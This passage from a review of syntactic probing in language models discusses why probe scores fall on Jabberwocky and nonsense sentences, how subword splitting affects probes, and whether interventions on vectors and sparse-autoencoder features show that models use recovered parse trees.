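All these experiments assume that replacing words removes the meaning. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, tested a similar assumption about five existing datasets of implausible, impossible or nonsensical sentences. They asked readers to rate how much sense 40 sentences from each dataset made, from 1 to 7, and then to rate them again after seeing a short context written by a language model.

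Readers judged only 45.5 per cent of the sentences purely nonsensical without a context, and 24.5 per cent with one. Ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale, so this count presumably includes more than the lowest rating. The average rating rose from about 3.9 to about 5.3 with a context. Both readers gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1, but raised it to 6 after reading that flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait seem to run. No context made sense of "The posterity conducts the origin".

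Readers agreed only weakly with one another (rank correlation 0.164), so the exact percentages are uncertain. In one dataset, readers found many sentences entirely sensible, such as "An entangled mammal plays". Sentences that put lifeless things in the role of people came closest to real nonsense.

Olsen and Padó did not rate the sentences from the probing studies, most of which are longer and have more words replaced. It is harder to imagine a context for a newspaper sentence with ten random words than for one about a thunderstorm and a portrait. But some sentences in Arps and colleagues' treebanks clearly make sense. "Can you cover for me today?" became "Can you go for me tomorrow?", and "Talked to Craig and the Court today" became "Talked to Emily and the viewer yesterday". These examples are not typical, because they come from a list of sentences whose probability under a language model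 rose after the substitution.

For a probe, the meaning of the whole sentence matters less than the relations between pairs of words. "Dutch publishing group" still makes sense inside a nonsensical sentence, so a probe that relies on meaning could still link its words correctly. Such phrases make a test too easy, so the small drops on the treebanks of Arps and colleagues may understate how much the probe depends on meaning. Chervenak's selection by LLR guards against this better than the other methods because it checks every pair of new words, but the words it selects are rarer.

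## Why scores fall on nonsense

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell reasoned that a probe that really extracts syntax should do just as well on Jabberwocky sentences as on ordinary ones. Chervenak made the same point about word pairs: "green" should stand in the same relation to "tree" as "consular" does, however odd a consular tree may be. Scores fall on both kinds of nonsense, so it seems to follow that probes use meaning. But the argument needs four premises:

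- The nonsense sentence has exactly one correct tree, the same as the original's.
- The grammatical information left in the sentence is enough to find that tree.
- The language model represents the tree as well as it does for the original sentence.
- A probe that reads only syntax works as well on the vectors of unfamiliar words as on those of familiar ones.

If all four assumptions hold, a lower score shows that the probe used meaning. If any of them fails, a probe that uses only syntax can also score lower.

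### Sentences with more than one correct tree

In "She saw the man with the telescope", she may have looked through the telescope, or the man may have been carrying it. Under Universal Dependencies, the trees for these two readings share five of their six links. The sixth joins "telescope" to either "saw" or "man". A treebank records only one of the two trees.

Content words often show what a prepositional phrase modifies. In "She saw the man with the beard", the phrase must describe the man, because people don't use beards to see. But in "She povicated the briticist with the blape", a blape could be a tool for povicating or something that briticists have. Nothing in the sentence shows which, so even a reader with perfect knowledge of English grammar has to guess. A wrong guess lowers the UUAS of this seven-word sentence by 17 points. It also changes 12 of the 21 distances between words by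 one link each, which lowers DSpr.

Such a reader does best by always choosing the more common attachment. If phrases like this attach to the verb 60 per cent of the time, the reader gets 40 per cent of them wrong and loses an average of 0.4 links per phrase. One such phrase in a 20-word sentence therefore lowers UUAS by an average of 2.1 points. A 20-word sentence would need about seven such phrases for these errors to explain the perceptron probe's drop of 15.4 points.

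The best scores of Kasai and Frank's parsers with and without content words differed by only about two points, which also suggests that the unavoidable loss is small. But the parsers were given correct part-of-speech tags. The unavoidable loss is probably larger for Jabberwocky sentences, because a reader has to work out whether "blapes" is a noun or a verb.

People make mistakes on nonsense too. Lasri, Seminck and co-authors compared people with BERT on subject–verb agreement in meaningless sentences. According to a summary by Arps and colleagues, people and BERT made similar errors, but BERT's accuracy fell further. If the same is true of whole trees, only part of the drop in probe scores is unavoidable.

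Ambiguity is unlikely to explain Chervenak's 24-point drop on real-word nonsense. Chervenak kept only sentences for which an automatic parser recovered the original tree. So where two attachments were possible, the parser chose the original one, and a reader who made the same choices would have lost no points.

### Grammatical facts that disappear with the words

Words carry grammatical information as well as meaning. "The waiter greeted the chef who went to the store" has only one tree, in which the last five words describe the chef. If the verb is "asked", those words could also be the question the waiter asked, and "went" would then depend on "asked". The difference is grammatical, because "ask" can take a question and "greet" cannot. Once "povicated" replaces "greeted", a reader can't tell whether the verb takes a question. A probe could therefore fail to link "went" to "chef" even if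 it had never used meaning.

The same is true of whether a verb takes one object, two or none. Pseudowords don't provide this information, and real words can provide the wrong information, as in "it stays the shuttle", where "stays" has an object it doesn't normally take.

The treebanks of Arps and colleagues give an estimate of how much this matters for real words. The table shows the percentage of correct heads that their probe found with multilingual BERT:

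| Test sentences | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| Replacements match part of speech, relation to the head and relations to dependents | 70.4 | 81.0 |
| Replacements match part of speech only | 66.0 | 79.7 |

With the looser match, scores drop by 8.2 points in English and 4.7 in German. The stricter match reduces the drop by 4.4 points in English, just over half, but by only 1.3 in German. It also leaves more of the original words in place, so some of the improvement may come from those words rather than from better grammar.

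### How models handle unfamiliar words

Unfamiliar words may also disrupt the language model itself, so that its vectors contain less information about the tree.

Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, is one sign of disruption. Arps and colleagues found that their replacements raised it for the vast majority of sentences. The increase was larger for the left-to-right model mGPT than for multilingual BERT, and mGPT's probe also lost more heads in all five languages. But of two models trained on English, RoBERTa had a larger increase in perplexity than GPT-2, and the probe lost 3.6 points on each. Diego-Simón and colleagues had likewise found that a probe's accuracy hardly depends on surprisal.

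The position of the head is a better clue. When a word comes before its head, a left-to-right model computes the word's vector before it reaches the head. It can anticipate the head more easily if the sentence makes sense. In German, mGPT's probe lost 9.3 points on links where the word comes before its head and 5.9 on links where the head comes first. The losses for multilingual BERT, which has access to both words, were 4.3 and 3.1 points. This suggests that part of mGPT's drop arises in the model rather than the probe.

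Some studies from 2026 test models on invented words without using a probe. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models the verb "blorked" from active sentences such as "The … has always blorked the …". Four nouns could be its subject and four others its object. Wilson and Frank then tested whether people and models put the nouns in the right places in passive sentences, such as "The … has always been blorked by the …". Neither the people nor the models had seen this verb in a passive sentence before.

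In one experiment the subjects were white things and the objects red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. The accuracy of the 40 people in the analysis did not reliably differ between active and passive sentences, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by a factor of 16. All the models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, did worse on passives. The result was the same with buildings as subjects and vehicles as objects. (Wilson and Frank excluded 16 people from one experiment and 22 from the other, mostly because they had not learned the active pattern.)

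A third experiment used people as subjects and drinks as objects, which suits verbs like "sip". BERT now did about equally well on both kinds of sentence, and Llama did better on passives, but GPT-2 and several other models still did worse on them. Wilson and Frank concluded that the models' syntactic knowledge remains tied to the meaning and distribution of particular words.

If they are right, a model may work out less of the syntax around a word when it cannot relate the word to a familiar one, and a probe would find less syntax as a result. But a Jabberwocky sentence is less demanding than this test, because the model does not have to transfer a verb to a construction where it has never seen that verb. The largest model in the study also has only 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

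Oba and Sugawara (2026) tested a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, on their benchmark *CxMP*, which measures whether models understand what grammatical constructions mean. After a sentence like "Anna bought Maria a gift", the model should give "The one who received the gift is Maria" a higher probability than the same sentence with "Anna" in place of "Maria". Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four constructions with pseudowords, and scores fell markedly in all four, to only slightly above chance. They fell less in the two constructions that contain a preposition, such as "into", which suggests that function words help the model recognise a construction.

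Since this test has no probe, the fall must come from the model. However, a model could find the right tree and still not work out who received what, so the result is only indirect evidence about syntax. Native speakers chose the right continuation for 96.65 per cent of a sample of ordinary items, but no such figure exists for the pseudoword versions. Oba and Sugawara warn that pseudowords may make a model seem less competent than it is.

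Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured how similar the distances between sentences are across 16 models. For each model, they averaged the vectors within each sentence and computed the distance between every two sentences, then correlated these distances between models. With 750 sentences of each kind, the correlation was highest for natural sentences, followed by lists of real words (0.38), Jabberwocky sentences (0.34) and lists of pseudowords (0.31).

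Sentence structure therefore added only 0.03 to the models' agreement when the words were meaningless. The gain could be this small even if the models had built clear and similar syntactic representations of the Jabberwocky sentences, because averaging over a sentence hides most of the information about which word depends on which. The similarity of two sentences also depends heavily on their topics, and Jabberwocky sentences have hardly any. The result shows that pseudowords change the vectors a good deal, but it doesn't show that the trees are missing.

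Even in people, nonsense may weaken the response to structure. Ramchand describes a study of 29 Dutch speakers who listened to sentences, Jabberwocky and word lists while researchers recorded their brain activity. Their brain rhythms followed the phrases of ordinary sentences most closely, and followed those of Jabberwocky no more closely than word lists. Dutch speakers know Dutch syntax, so a weaker signal on nonsense does not show that a system lacks syntax.

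### Words that split into pieces

Language models split rare words, including pseudowords, into pieces. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) give Italian examples in *Pseudowords as probes*. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real diminutive ending. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a recognisable Italian word part.

Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of a word's pieces, while Hall Maudslay and Cotterell kept only the first. Suppose a model splits "povicated" into "po", "vic" and "ated". The last piece contains the ending, which is the best sign that the word is a verb. If only that piece's vector reflected the ending, averaging would keep a third of this information and using the first piece would lose all of it.

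The damage may be limited in BERT, because its layers mix information from all the pieces, so the vector for "po" can reflect the ending. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for "po" is the same whether the word continues as "povicated" or "povicating". This may be why GPT-2 dropped below the chain of neighbouring words under the structural probe, while BERT and RoBERTa stayed slightly above the Majority tree. The problem would be much less visible in ordinary sentences, which contain fewer split words.

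The results of Arps and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They averaged the pieces and used real words, and GPT-2 lost no more heads than RoBERTa. But GPT-2 started from a much lower score, 53.1 per cent compared with 70.9, so its score had less room to fall.

Splitting words into pieces also changes their positions, because BERT numbers pieces rather than words. In "I povicated your briticists very much", "I" and "your" are two words apart, but they are four positions apart if "povicated" has three pieces. A probe trained on ordinary sentences, where most words are a single piece, has learned how gaps in position usually relate to distance in the parse tree. On Jabberwocky sentences it would tend to overestimate the tree distance between nearby words, even if it made no use of word meaning.

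The FastText baseline has one vector for the whole word, so it does not have to choose among pieces. BERT's lead over this baseline on Jabberwocky sentences may therefore understate what BERT adds. Comparisons with layer 0 may overstate it, because at that layer the pieces have not yet exchanged information, and the vector for "po" contains nothing about the rest of the word.

Chen and colleagues found that FastText also picks up more from the spelling of pseudowords than language models do. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. FastText agreed with their choices 66.3 per cent of the time, while five language models agreed between 48.5 and 58.8 per cent of the time, with 50 per cent expected by chance. In another experiment, speakers saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words. The best language model agreed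 with their choices 59.7 per cent of the time, close to FastText's 58.1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' weakness may be partly due to splitting and to a shortage of Italian training text. Their experiments tested hints of meaning, not grammatical endings, so they show only that a model can miss spelling regularities that people notice. The 60 speakers also agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so pseudowords carry a little meaning for people.

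Researchers could easily measure the effect of splitting by rerunning the Jabberwocky experiment with each word's pieces averaged, or with only its last piece. They could also test the probe on ordinary sentences whose words split into as many pieces as the pseudowords do.

### What the probe learned from ordinary sentences

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's own explanation is that the probes learned to use meaning, because it helps on the ordinary sentences they trained on. Chervenak's finding that links between two content words suffered most fits this explanation. But a modest drop is weak evidence for it, because scores also fall when the vectors contain no meaning. Arps and colleagues tested their probe on a version of multilingual BERT with random weights. These are the losses on real-word nonsense, in percentage points of correct heads:

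| Language | Trained model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| English | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| German | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Russian | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Random weights contain no information about what words mean. The probe may have learned from the treebank that particular words belong together, or the replacements may have removed grammatical information. Either could lower scores by three or four points without the language model supplying any information about meaning.

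Scores may also fall because the language model itself uses meaning to work out syntax, as people do. BERT might attach "with the beard" to "man" because of what it has learned about beards. Its vectors would then contain the correct tree, and a purely syntactic probe could read it. With pseudowords, BERT would have to guess, and the probe's score would fall even though the probe never used meaning. Nonsense tests alone therefore cannot show whether the probe or the model uses meaning.

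Training the probe on nonsense can help, as in the 2022 study of phrases by Arps and colleagues. Besides rebuilding full trees, their classifiers had to name the smallest phrase containing two given words, and to say where a word stands in its phrase, for instance at the beginning. These are the percentages they got right with RoBERTa, where "nonsense" is the text with two thirds of its words replaced:

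| Task | Trained and tested on ordinary text | Trained on nonsense, tested on ordinary text | Trained and tested on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest common phrase | 84.4 | 78.6 | 73.7 |
| Position in phrase | 95.9 | 93.6 | 90.2 |
| Position and type of phrase | 90.7 | 85.3 | 81.5 |

For the smallest common phrase, training the classifier on nonsense instead of ordinary text lowers its score on ordinary text by 5.8 points. This drop is a rough upper limit on what the classifier gained there by learning to use meaning, since some of it may come from the mismatch between training and test text. The nonsense-trained classifier scores another 4.9 points lower on nonsense. The classifier is the same in both tests, so most of this second drop probably comes from the sentences or from RoBERTa's vectors for them. A learned reliance on meaning would then explain at most about half of the total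 difference.

The classifier's lead over one trained on a randomized BERT fell only slightly, from 26.5 points with ordinary text to 25.2 with nonsense. RoBERTa's training therefore helps almost as much with this task when the sentences make no sense. These results are for phrases and real words, though, and the proportions could be quite different for dependency trees and pseudowords.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

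The explanations predict different results in three experiments:

| Experiment | If the probe uses meaning | If the model's vectors are worse | If the sentence no longer determines the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the probe on nonsense | Most of the drop disappears | Most of the drop remains | Most of the drop remains |
| Ask people to parse the same sentences | People find the original trees | People find the original trees | People miss some of them too |
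| Replace one word class at a time | Links between content words suffer most | Links between unchanged words suffer too | Phrases and clauses with several possible heads suffer most |

None of the studies discussed here trained the structural probe on Jabberwocky sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few pseudowords, but a generator such as Wuggy, which Oba and Sugawara used, can produce a match for almost any real word. Training on Jabberwocky sentences would also let the probe adapt to split words, so a smaller drop in scores would not by itself prove that the original probe had used meaning. Averaging the pieces of each split word in both conditions would reduce this problem.

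Human parses would set a realistic upper limit for a probe's score on nonsense sentences. If people recovered 95 per cent of the links in ordinary sentences and 90 per cent in their Jabberwocky versions, five points of a probe's drop would not be due to the probe or the model. The studies by Arps and colleagues and by Chervenak did not measure how accurately people parse nonsense sentences, because their raters only judged whether sentences were grammatical or similar to the originals. To measure this, a study would need to show people only the nonsense sentence and ask which other word each word belongs with.

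Wu and Khosla replaced one word class at a time, but they measured agreement between models, not probe scores. Changing a single noun, verb or adjective to a pseudoword left agreement at about 0.48 in each case, far above the 0.34 for full Jabberwocky. One unfamiliar word, whatever its class, evidently does little damage to the overall representation of a sentence. However, the method replaces only one word per sentence and averages all the word vectors into one, so it could easily miss a change in one or two links between words.

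The same design would be more informative with a probe, especially if researchers replaced all the verbs or all the nouns in a sentence and then examined the links between unchanged words. In "I povicated your briticists very much", the link between "very" and "much" does not depend on what "povicate" means or whether it takes an object. If the probe failed to recover that link, the most likely cause would be that the unfamiliar words had disturbed the vectors of their neighbours.

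## Whether the recovered tree predicts what the model does

A high probe score shows that a model's vectors contain enough information to recover a sentence's tree. It does not show that this information is specifically syntactic or that the model uses it. A model could store a perfect tree of "The chef who went to the store was out of food" and still predict "was" without using it, for example because one of its vectors also records that the subject is singular.

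Some researchers test whether the model uses the recovered tree by comparing probe scores with the model's grammatical choices. Others edit the model's vectors until the probe finds a different tree, then check whether the model's predictions change to match.

### Probe scores and grammatical choices in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues asked whether models with more recoverable trees also make better grammatical choices. They tested 32 open models, with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test suites covering 13 areas of English grammar. Each suite has 1,000 pairs of sentences generated from templates, such as:

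- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

They trained three probes on automatic parses of the Penn Treebank, after subtracting each word's layer 0 vector. Besides the structural probe, they used Limisiewicz and Mareček's rotating version of it and a head-word probe, which learns to pick out each word's head. They ran each model's best probes on the acceptable BLiMP sentences and fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy from the probe's score:

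| Probe | Coefficient | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A coefficient of 0.133 means that models with a UUAS ten points higher were about 1.3 points more accurate on average. UUAS accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and a slope this steep would appear by chance in about 12 per cent of samples.

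Only one of the 13 areas showed a significant correlation, anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", where "herself" would be wrong. The structural probe predicted accuracy there with an adjusted R² of 0.268 (p = 0.019 after correcting for the number of tests). The rotating probe did slightly better, but the head-word probe did not predict it. For subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect the tree to matter, all three coefficients were slightly negative.

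### A control probe without syntax

Models with better vectors overall may score higher on both probes and grammar tests, even if the trees don't affect their output. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues built a control probe with a meaningful but non-syntactic target, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which have random answers.

The control probe learns to recover distances between word vectors from GloVe, a set of non-contextual embeddings. It is trained only on pairs of words in a sentence that share a fine-grained part of speech, so it gains nothing from telling parts of speech apart. When tested on 500 words, each in ten sentences, the probe's map removed nearly all the variation that context causes in a word's vector.

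The control probe nevertheless predicted accuracy on irregular forms, such as choosing "broke" over "broken" (coefficient 0.287, p = 0.009). Its adjusted R² of 0.299 was about the same as the structural probe's for anaphor agreement. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that an isolated correlation between a probe and one area of grammar is not evidence that syntactic representations explain the model's behaviour. A version of the control trained on the head-word probe's best layers also predicted overall BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.031), which none of the syntactic probes did, although the effect was tiny.

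The control does not explain the anaphor result. It did not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's coefficient almost unchanged, at 0.168. Irregular forms depend heavily on knowledge of individual words, so a probe for word vectors may be somewhat related to them. But the control's success on irregular forms still shows that a probe can predict accuracy in one area of grammar without recovering any tree.

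### The link that decides the pair

UUAS covers every link in a sentence, but most links are irrelevant to the choice between the two versions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked at single critical links, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate", in four difficult suites. Two suites had a distracting noun near the verb, and two had clauses introduced by words like "what". In three of the four, recovering the link and choosing the right sentence went together in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models.

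These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. Suppose that in 100 pairs the probe recovers the link 80 times and the model chooses correctly 40 times. If the two are unrelated, they will match in about 44 pairs. If the model succeeds only when the probe recovers the link, they will match in 60, the most possible. A match rate of 60 per cent could therefore mean that the model depends completely on the link. Success rates varied widely in these suites, so the match rates alone are weak evidence that the model does not use the link.

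In 21 of the 32 models, the distance that the probe measures also cannot have influenced the choice between "aggravate" and "aggravates". These models process text from left to right, so they make the choice before they compute a vector for the verb, and the probe needs that vector to find the link. The vectors for the earlier words may still have influenced the choice.

### What a correlation across models can miss

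The correlation between UUAS and accuracy depends on how much the models differ in UUAS, as well as on how strongly the tree affects their choices. Suppose that each point of UUAS raises accuracy by half a point, and that other influences cause accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. If UUAS has a standard deviation of 8 points across models, the correlation is 0.71. If UUAS has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.24, even though each point of UUAS still raises accuracy by half a point.

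Limited variation in BLiMP scores is probably not the main difficulty. Graichen and colleagues found large differences between models within each area of grammar, and models that did well in one area generally did well in the others. But their review covers a different set of models, and for the head-word probe, Agarwal and colleagues noted that accuracy varied too little to reveal a relationship.

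The sample is also small. The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between UUAS and overall accuracy. With 32 independent models, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.57, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. But many of the models belong to the same families, such as GPT-2 or Pythia, so the real uncertainty is greater. The study shows that a probe score predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy poorly, but not that the two are unrelated.

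A comparison between models also doesn't test what happens inside any one of them. If all 32 models relied on their trees to the same extent and failed for other reasons, the correlation would be zero. Agarwal and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing, within each model, the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model got right with that of sentences from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 suites had at least five models in which the average was significantly higher for the correct pairs. This is better evidence against a close connection, although it again uses the score for the whole tree.

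They did not edit any vectors, because their mostly negative results left no correlation to explain. That reason is not convincing, since a cause that operates equally in every model produces no correlation across models.

### Editing the tree inside BERT

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested for a causal effect by changing the tree that a probe finds. They used sentences with two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If she saw both of them, the missing verb is "were". If "the dog" begins a new clause, it is "was". Their method has four steps:

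1. Run BERT-large up to a chosen layer and apply a probe trained on that layer.
2. Pick one of the two trees and measure the probe's error against it.
3. Change the word vectors in small steps to reduce the error, without changing the probe.
4. Pass the new vectors through BERT's remaining layers and record its prediction for the missing word.

If BERT uses the same information as the probe, editing the vectors towards the first tree should make "were" more likely.

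The distance probes produced this effect. With a three-layer, non-linear version, the tree for "were" significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at several layers, including 6 to 14. The linear structural probe had a weaker effect. Results were similar for "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where an adverb such as "immediately" fits one tree and a subject such as "she" fits the other.

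Edits based on the depth probe had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, edits based on any of the probes failed. In one test, the model was given "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked "Who had the telescope?" The edited vectors gave the intended trees, but the model's answers did not follow them. Tucker and colleagues thought that this model might not use the syntax their probes detected, but said they could not prove it.

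Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, gave another possible reason for such failures. If a vector contains two copies of the tree, and the probe uses one while the model uses the other, editing the probe's copy has no effect on the model, even though the model depends on the tree.

They found signs of such duplication in BERT-base. They estimated that the first half of each vector contains 2.2 nats of information about the word's depth in the tree (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second half contains 2.6. If the halves contained different information, the whole vector would contain 4.8 nats, but they estimated only 2.7.

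They hid a random part of each vector while training the probe, so that it could not rely on a single copy. With 40 per cent of the numbers hidden, edits through the depth probe changed BERT's predictions, while edits through a depth probe trained without hiding had little or no effect. With the new probes, they also found evidence that some further-trained models use syntactic information, where the earlier method had found none, and they improved a question-answering model by adding syntactic information to its vectors. The negative results of 2021 may therefore have come from the probes rather than the models.

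But broader edits are also more likely to change something other than the tree. The vectors for "boy" and "dog" might directly encode that the two words belong to a plural phrase. If an edit towards the first tree also strengthened that information, BERT would favour "were" without using the tree. Comparing two valid trees for the same sentence rules out general damage to the vectors but not this kind of side effect.

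### Editing GPT-2's parse

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 on sentences whose structure becomes clear only later. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" can be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause that continues with "went on". The structural probe first linked "party" to "left". GPT-2 could not revise the vectors for those two words when it reached "went", but the vector for "went" was closer to that for "party" than the vector for "left" was, so the spanning tree linked "party" to "went" instead.

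Eisape and colleagues trained probes to represent unfinished sentences by imitating a parser that works from left to right. At each step, the parser either links two unfinished parts or takes in the next word. One probe based this decision on the structural probe's distances and depths, another used a small neural network, and a third used a network that did not keep track of the unfinished parts.

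The neural-network probe that tracked the unfinished parts also predicted GPT-2's behaviour. Replacing "left" with an intransitive verb such as "performed" moved both the probe and the model's own predictions towards the reading with a new clause.

They then edited the vectors in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL towards one reading of the sentence before the model predicted the next word. With this neural-network probe, the continuation that matched that reading became more likely in both models. The largest effect was at layer 2 of GPT-2, where the continuation with a new clause became about eight times as likely on average. (They also give this as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of about 20. A factor of eight is 3 bits.) They still described the effects as small in absolute terms.

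Edits through the other two probes, including the one based on tree distances, did not have the expected effect. The tree-distance probe is the closest of the three to Hewitt and Manning's. The experiment is therefore evidence that GPT-2 uses some information about sentence structure, but it does not support the more specific idea that GPT-2 uses distances between vectors as a tree. Duplicate copies are a less likely explanation here, because Eisape and colleagues also hid part of the vectors when training the probes for this test.

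### Interventions that do not start from a tree

Hanna and Mueller (2024) objected in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that Eisape and colleagues' probe assumes a parsing procedure that a language model is unlikely to follow. They instead used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders are trained without parse trees, so they cannot learn grammar from a treebank.

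In Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model, Hanna and Mueller looked for the features that most affected the model's prediction of the next word after fragments like "After the politician signed the bill". A comma after this fragment suggests that "the bill" is the object of "signed", while "was" suggests that it begins a new clause. Many of the influential features detected single words, including "the", but some in the later layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

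The model normally preferred the comma. Switching the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and changing the features for ends of clauses, reversed this preference. Changing the same number of random features did nothing. Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe like Eisape and colleagues' on the model and found that the same features were responsible for the probe's decisions. This is some of the best evidence that a syntactic probe can detect information a model uses.

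However, a feature that marks "bill" as an object does not identify its verb, so the model could use such features without having a full tree. The features they found also did not reproduce the full model's preferences accurately. And when the larger Gemma-2-2b answered questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", it used almost none of the features that had guided its next-word predictions. A model may therefore use syntactic information for one task but not another.

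*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) reports a less clear result for attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Earlier work had found four heads in the small GPT-2 that usually connect a verb to its subject. In sentences like "The flower by the bed is…", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to connect "is" only to "bed". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "blooming", which suits the flower, and "made", which suits the bed. On a scale from 0 (the model treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject), the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

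On this measure, the effect was not reliably larger than when the same was done to four random heads, but it was larger on a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network, which would fit the duplication found in BERT. Their test covers only 48 sentences and one construction, but it shows that a component can follow syntax closely without controlling the model's choice.

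*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) edits parts of networks' internal representations in tasks such as turning active sentences into passive ones. Edits that followed sentence structure produced the intended output with high accuracy, while edits that followed only word order had low accuracy. This is evidence that the successful edits do more than move words to different positions.

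*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) warns that edits that depend on training can also overfit. Such edits therefore need testing on new kinds of sentences. The BERT and GPT-2 experiments used only a few sentence templates, so it is unclear how far their effects extend to ordinary text. Graichen and colleagues found interventions in only 19 per cent of studies.

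### Family trees and metro maps

The polar probe, in which distance shows whether two words are related and direction shows how, also works on relations that have nothing to do with grammar. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave language models descriptions of spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, social interactions and the order of numerical variables. A description might say that the ball is left of the plane and below the shirt, with the facts in random order. They followed each description with a list of its items in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and probed the vectors of the names in this list.

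In such a list, the grammatical links between the names are the same no matter who is related to whom. Yet in Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.80 for structures the probe had not been trained on. With random weights, it was close to zero. Scores fell considerably with new names but stayed well above chance. Larger structures were also harder to recover.

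When the probe's error was larger, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score on a task where it had to name a related item. Moving the vectors along the probe's directions also changed the probability of that answer, so here too the probe had found information that affects the model's output.

A linear map that turns relations into distances is therefore not specific to syntax. The relations it recovers depend on its training target and on the information in the vectors. Even a probe trained on a treebank could recover many subject and object links from information about who does what to whom. In "The pilot follows the teacher", for example, the verb's grammatical subject is also the person doing the following. The semantic probes for different domains used largely separate parts of the vector space, although those for spatial layouts and numerical order overlapped. Comparing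 these parts with the part a syntactic probe uses would help show whether the syntactic probe also relies on semantic relations.

### Grammatical differences outside the training trees

Chen and Chin tested whether the structural probe detects grammatical distinctions that its training trees do not contain. The probe's distance between the embedded subject and verb was shorter in sentences like "What did she think he ate?" than in sentences like "What did she expect him to eat?" To explain this, Chen and Chin proposed that models represent words as closer together when they belong to the same phase, which in Chomsky's minimalist theory is a part of a sentence that the grammar completes as a unit. The embedded clause "he ate" is complete in this sense and counts as a phase, but "him to eat" is not.

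The difference does not depend on the meanings of "think" and "expect". In all 13 models, the distance was still larger in "What did she expect him to eat?" than in "What did she expect he ate?".

They also replaced the vector of "expect" with that of a verb like "think". Their theory predicts that this will increase the distance between "what" and the embedded subject, and reduce the distance between that subject and its verb. In 8 of the 13 models, both changes occurred, and the reverse replacement produced the opposite changes. The probe compared the same words in the same positions of an unchanged sentence, so neither an additional "to" nor a different verb ending can explain the changes.

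These results suggest that the probe detects finer grammatical differences than those marked in its training treebank, but they are weaker evidence for phases. On Chen and Chin's account, a complete clause contains one boundary that increases the distance between subject and verb and another that reduces it. The theory does not specify which effect should be stronger, so it predicts a shorter distance with "think" than with "expect", but not a shorter distance with "think" than with "see". Chen and Chin therefore call phases one possible explanation.

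Chen and Chin left open whether the model's output depends on this difference. A direct test would replace the vector of "expect" in "What did she expect" and check whether the model becomes more likely to continue with "he" and less likely with "him".
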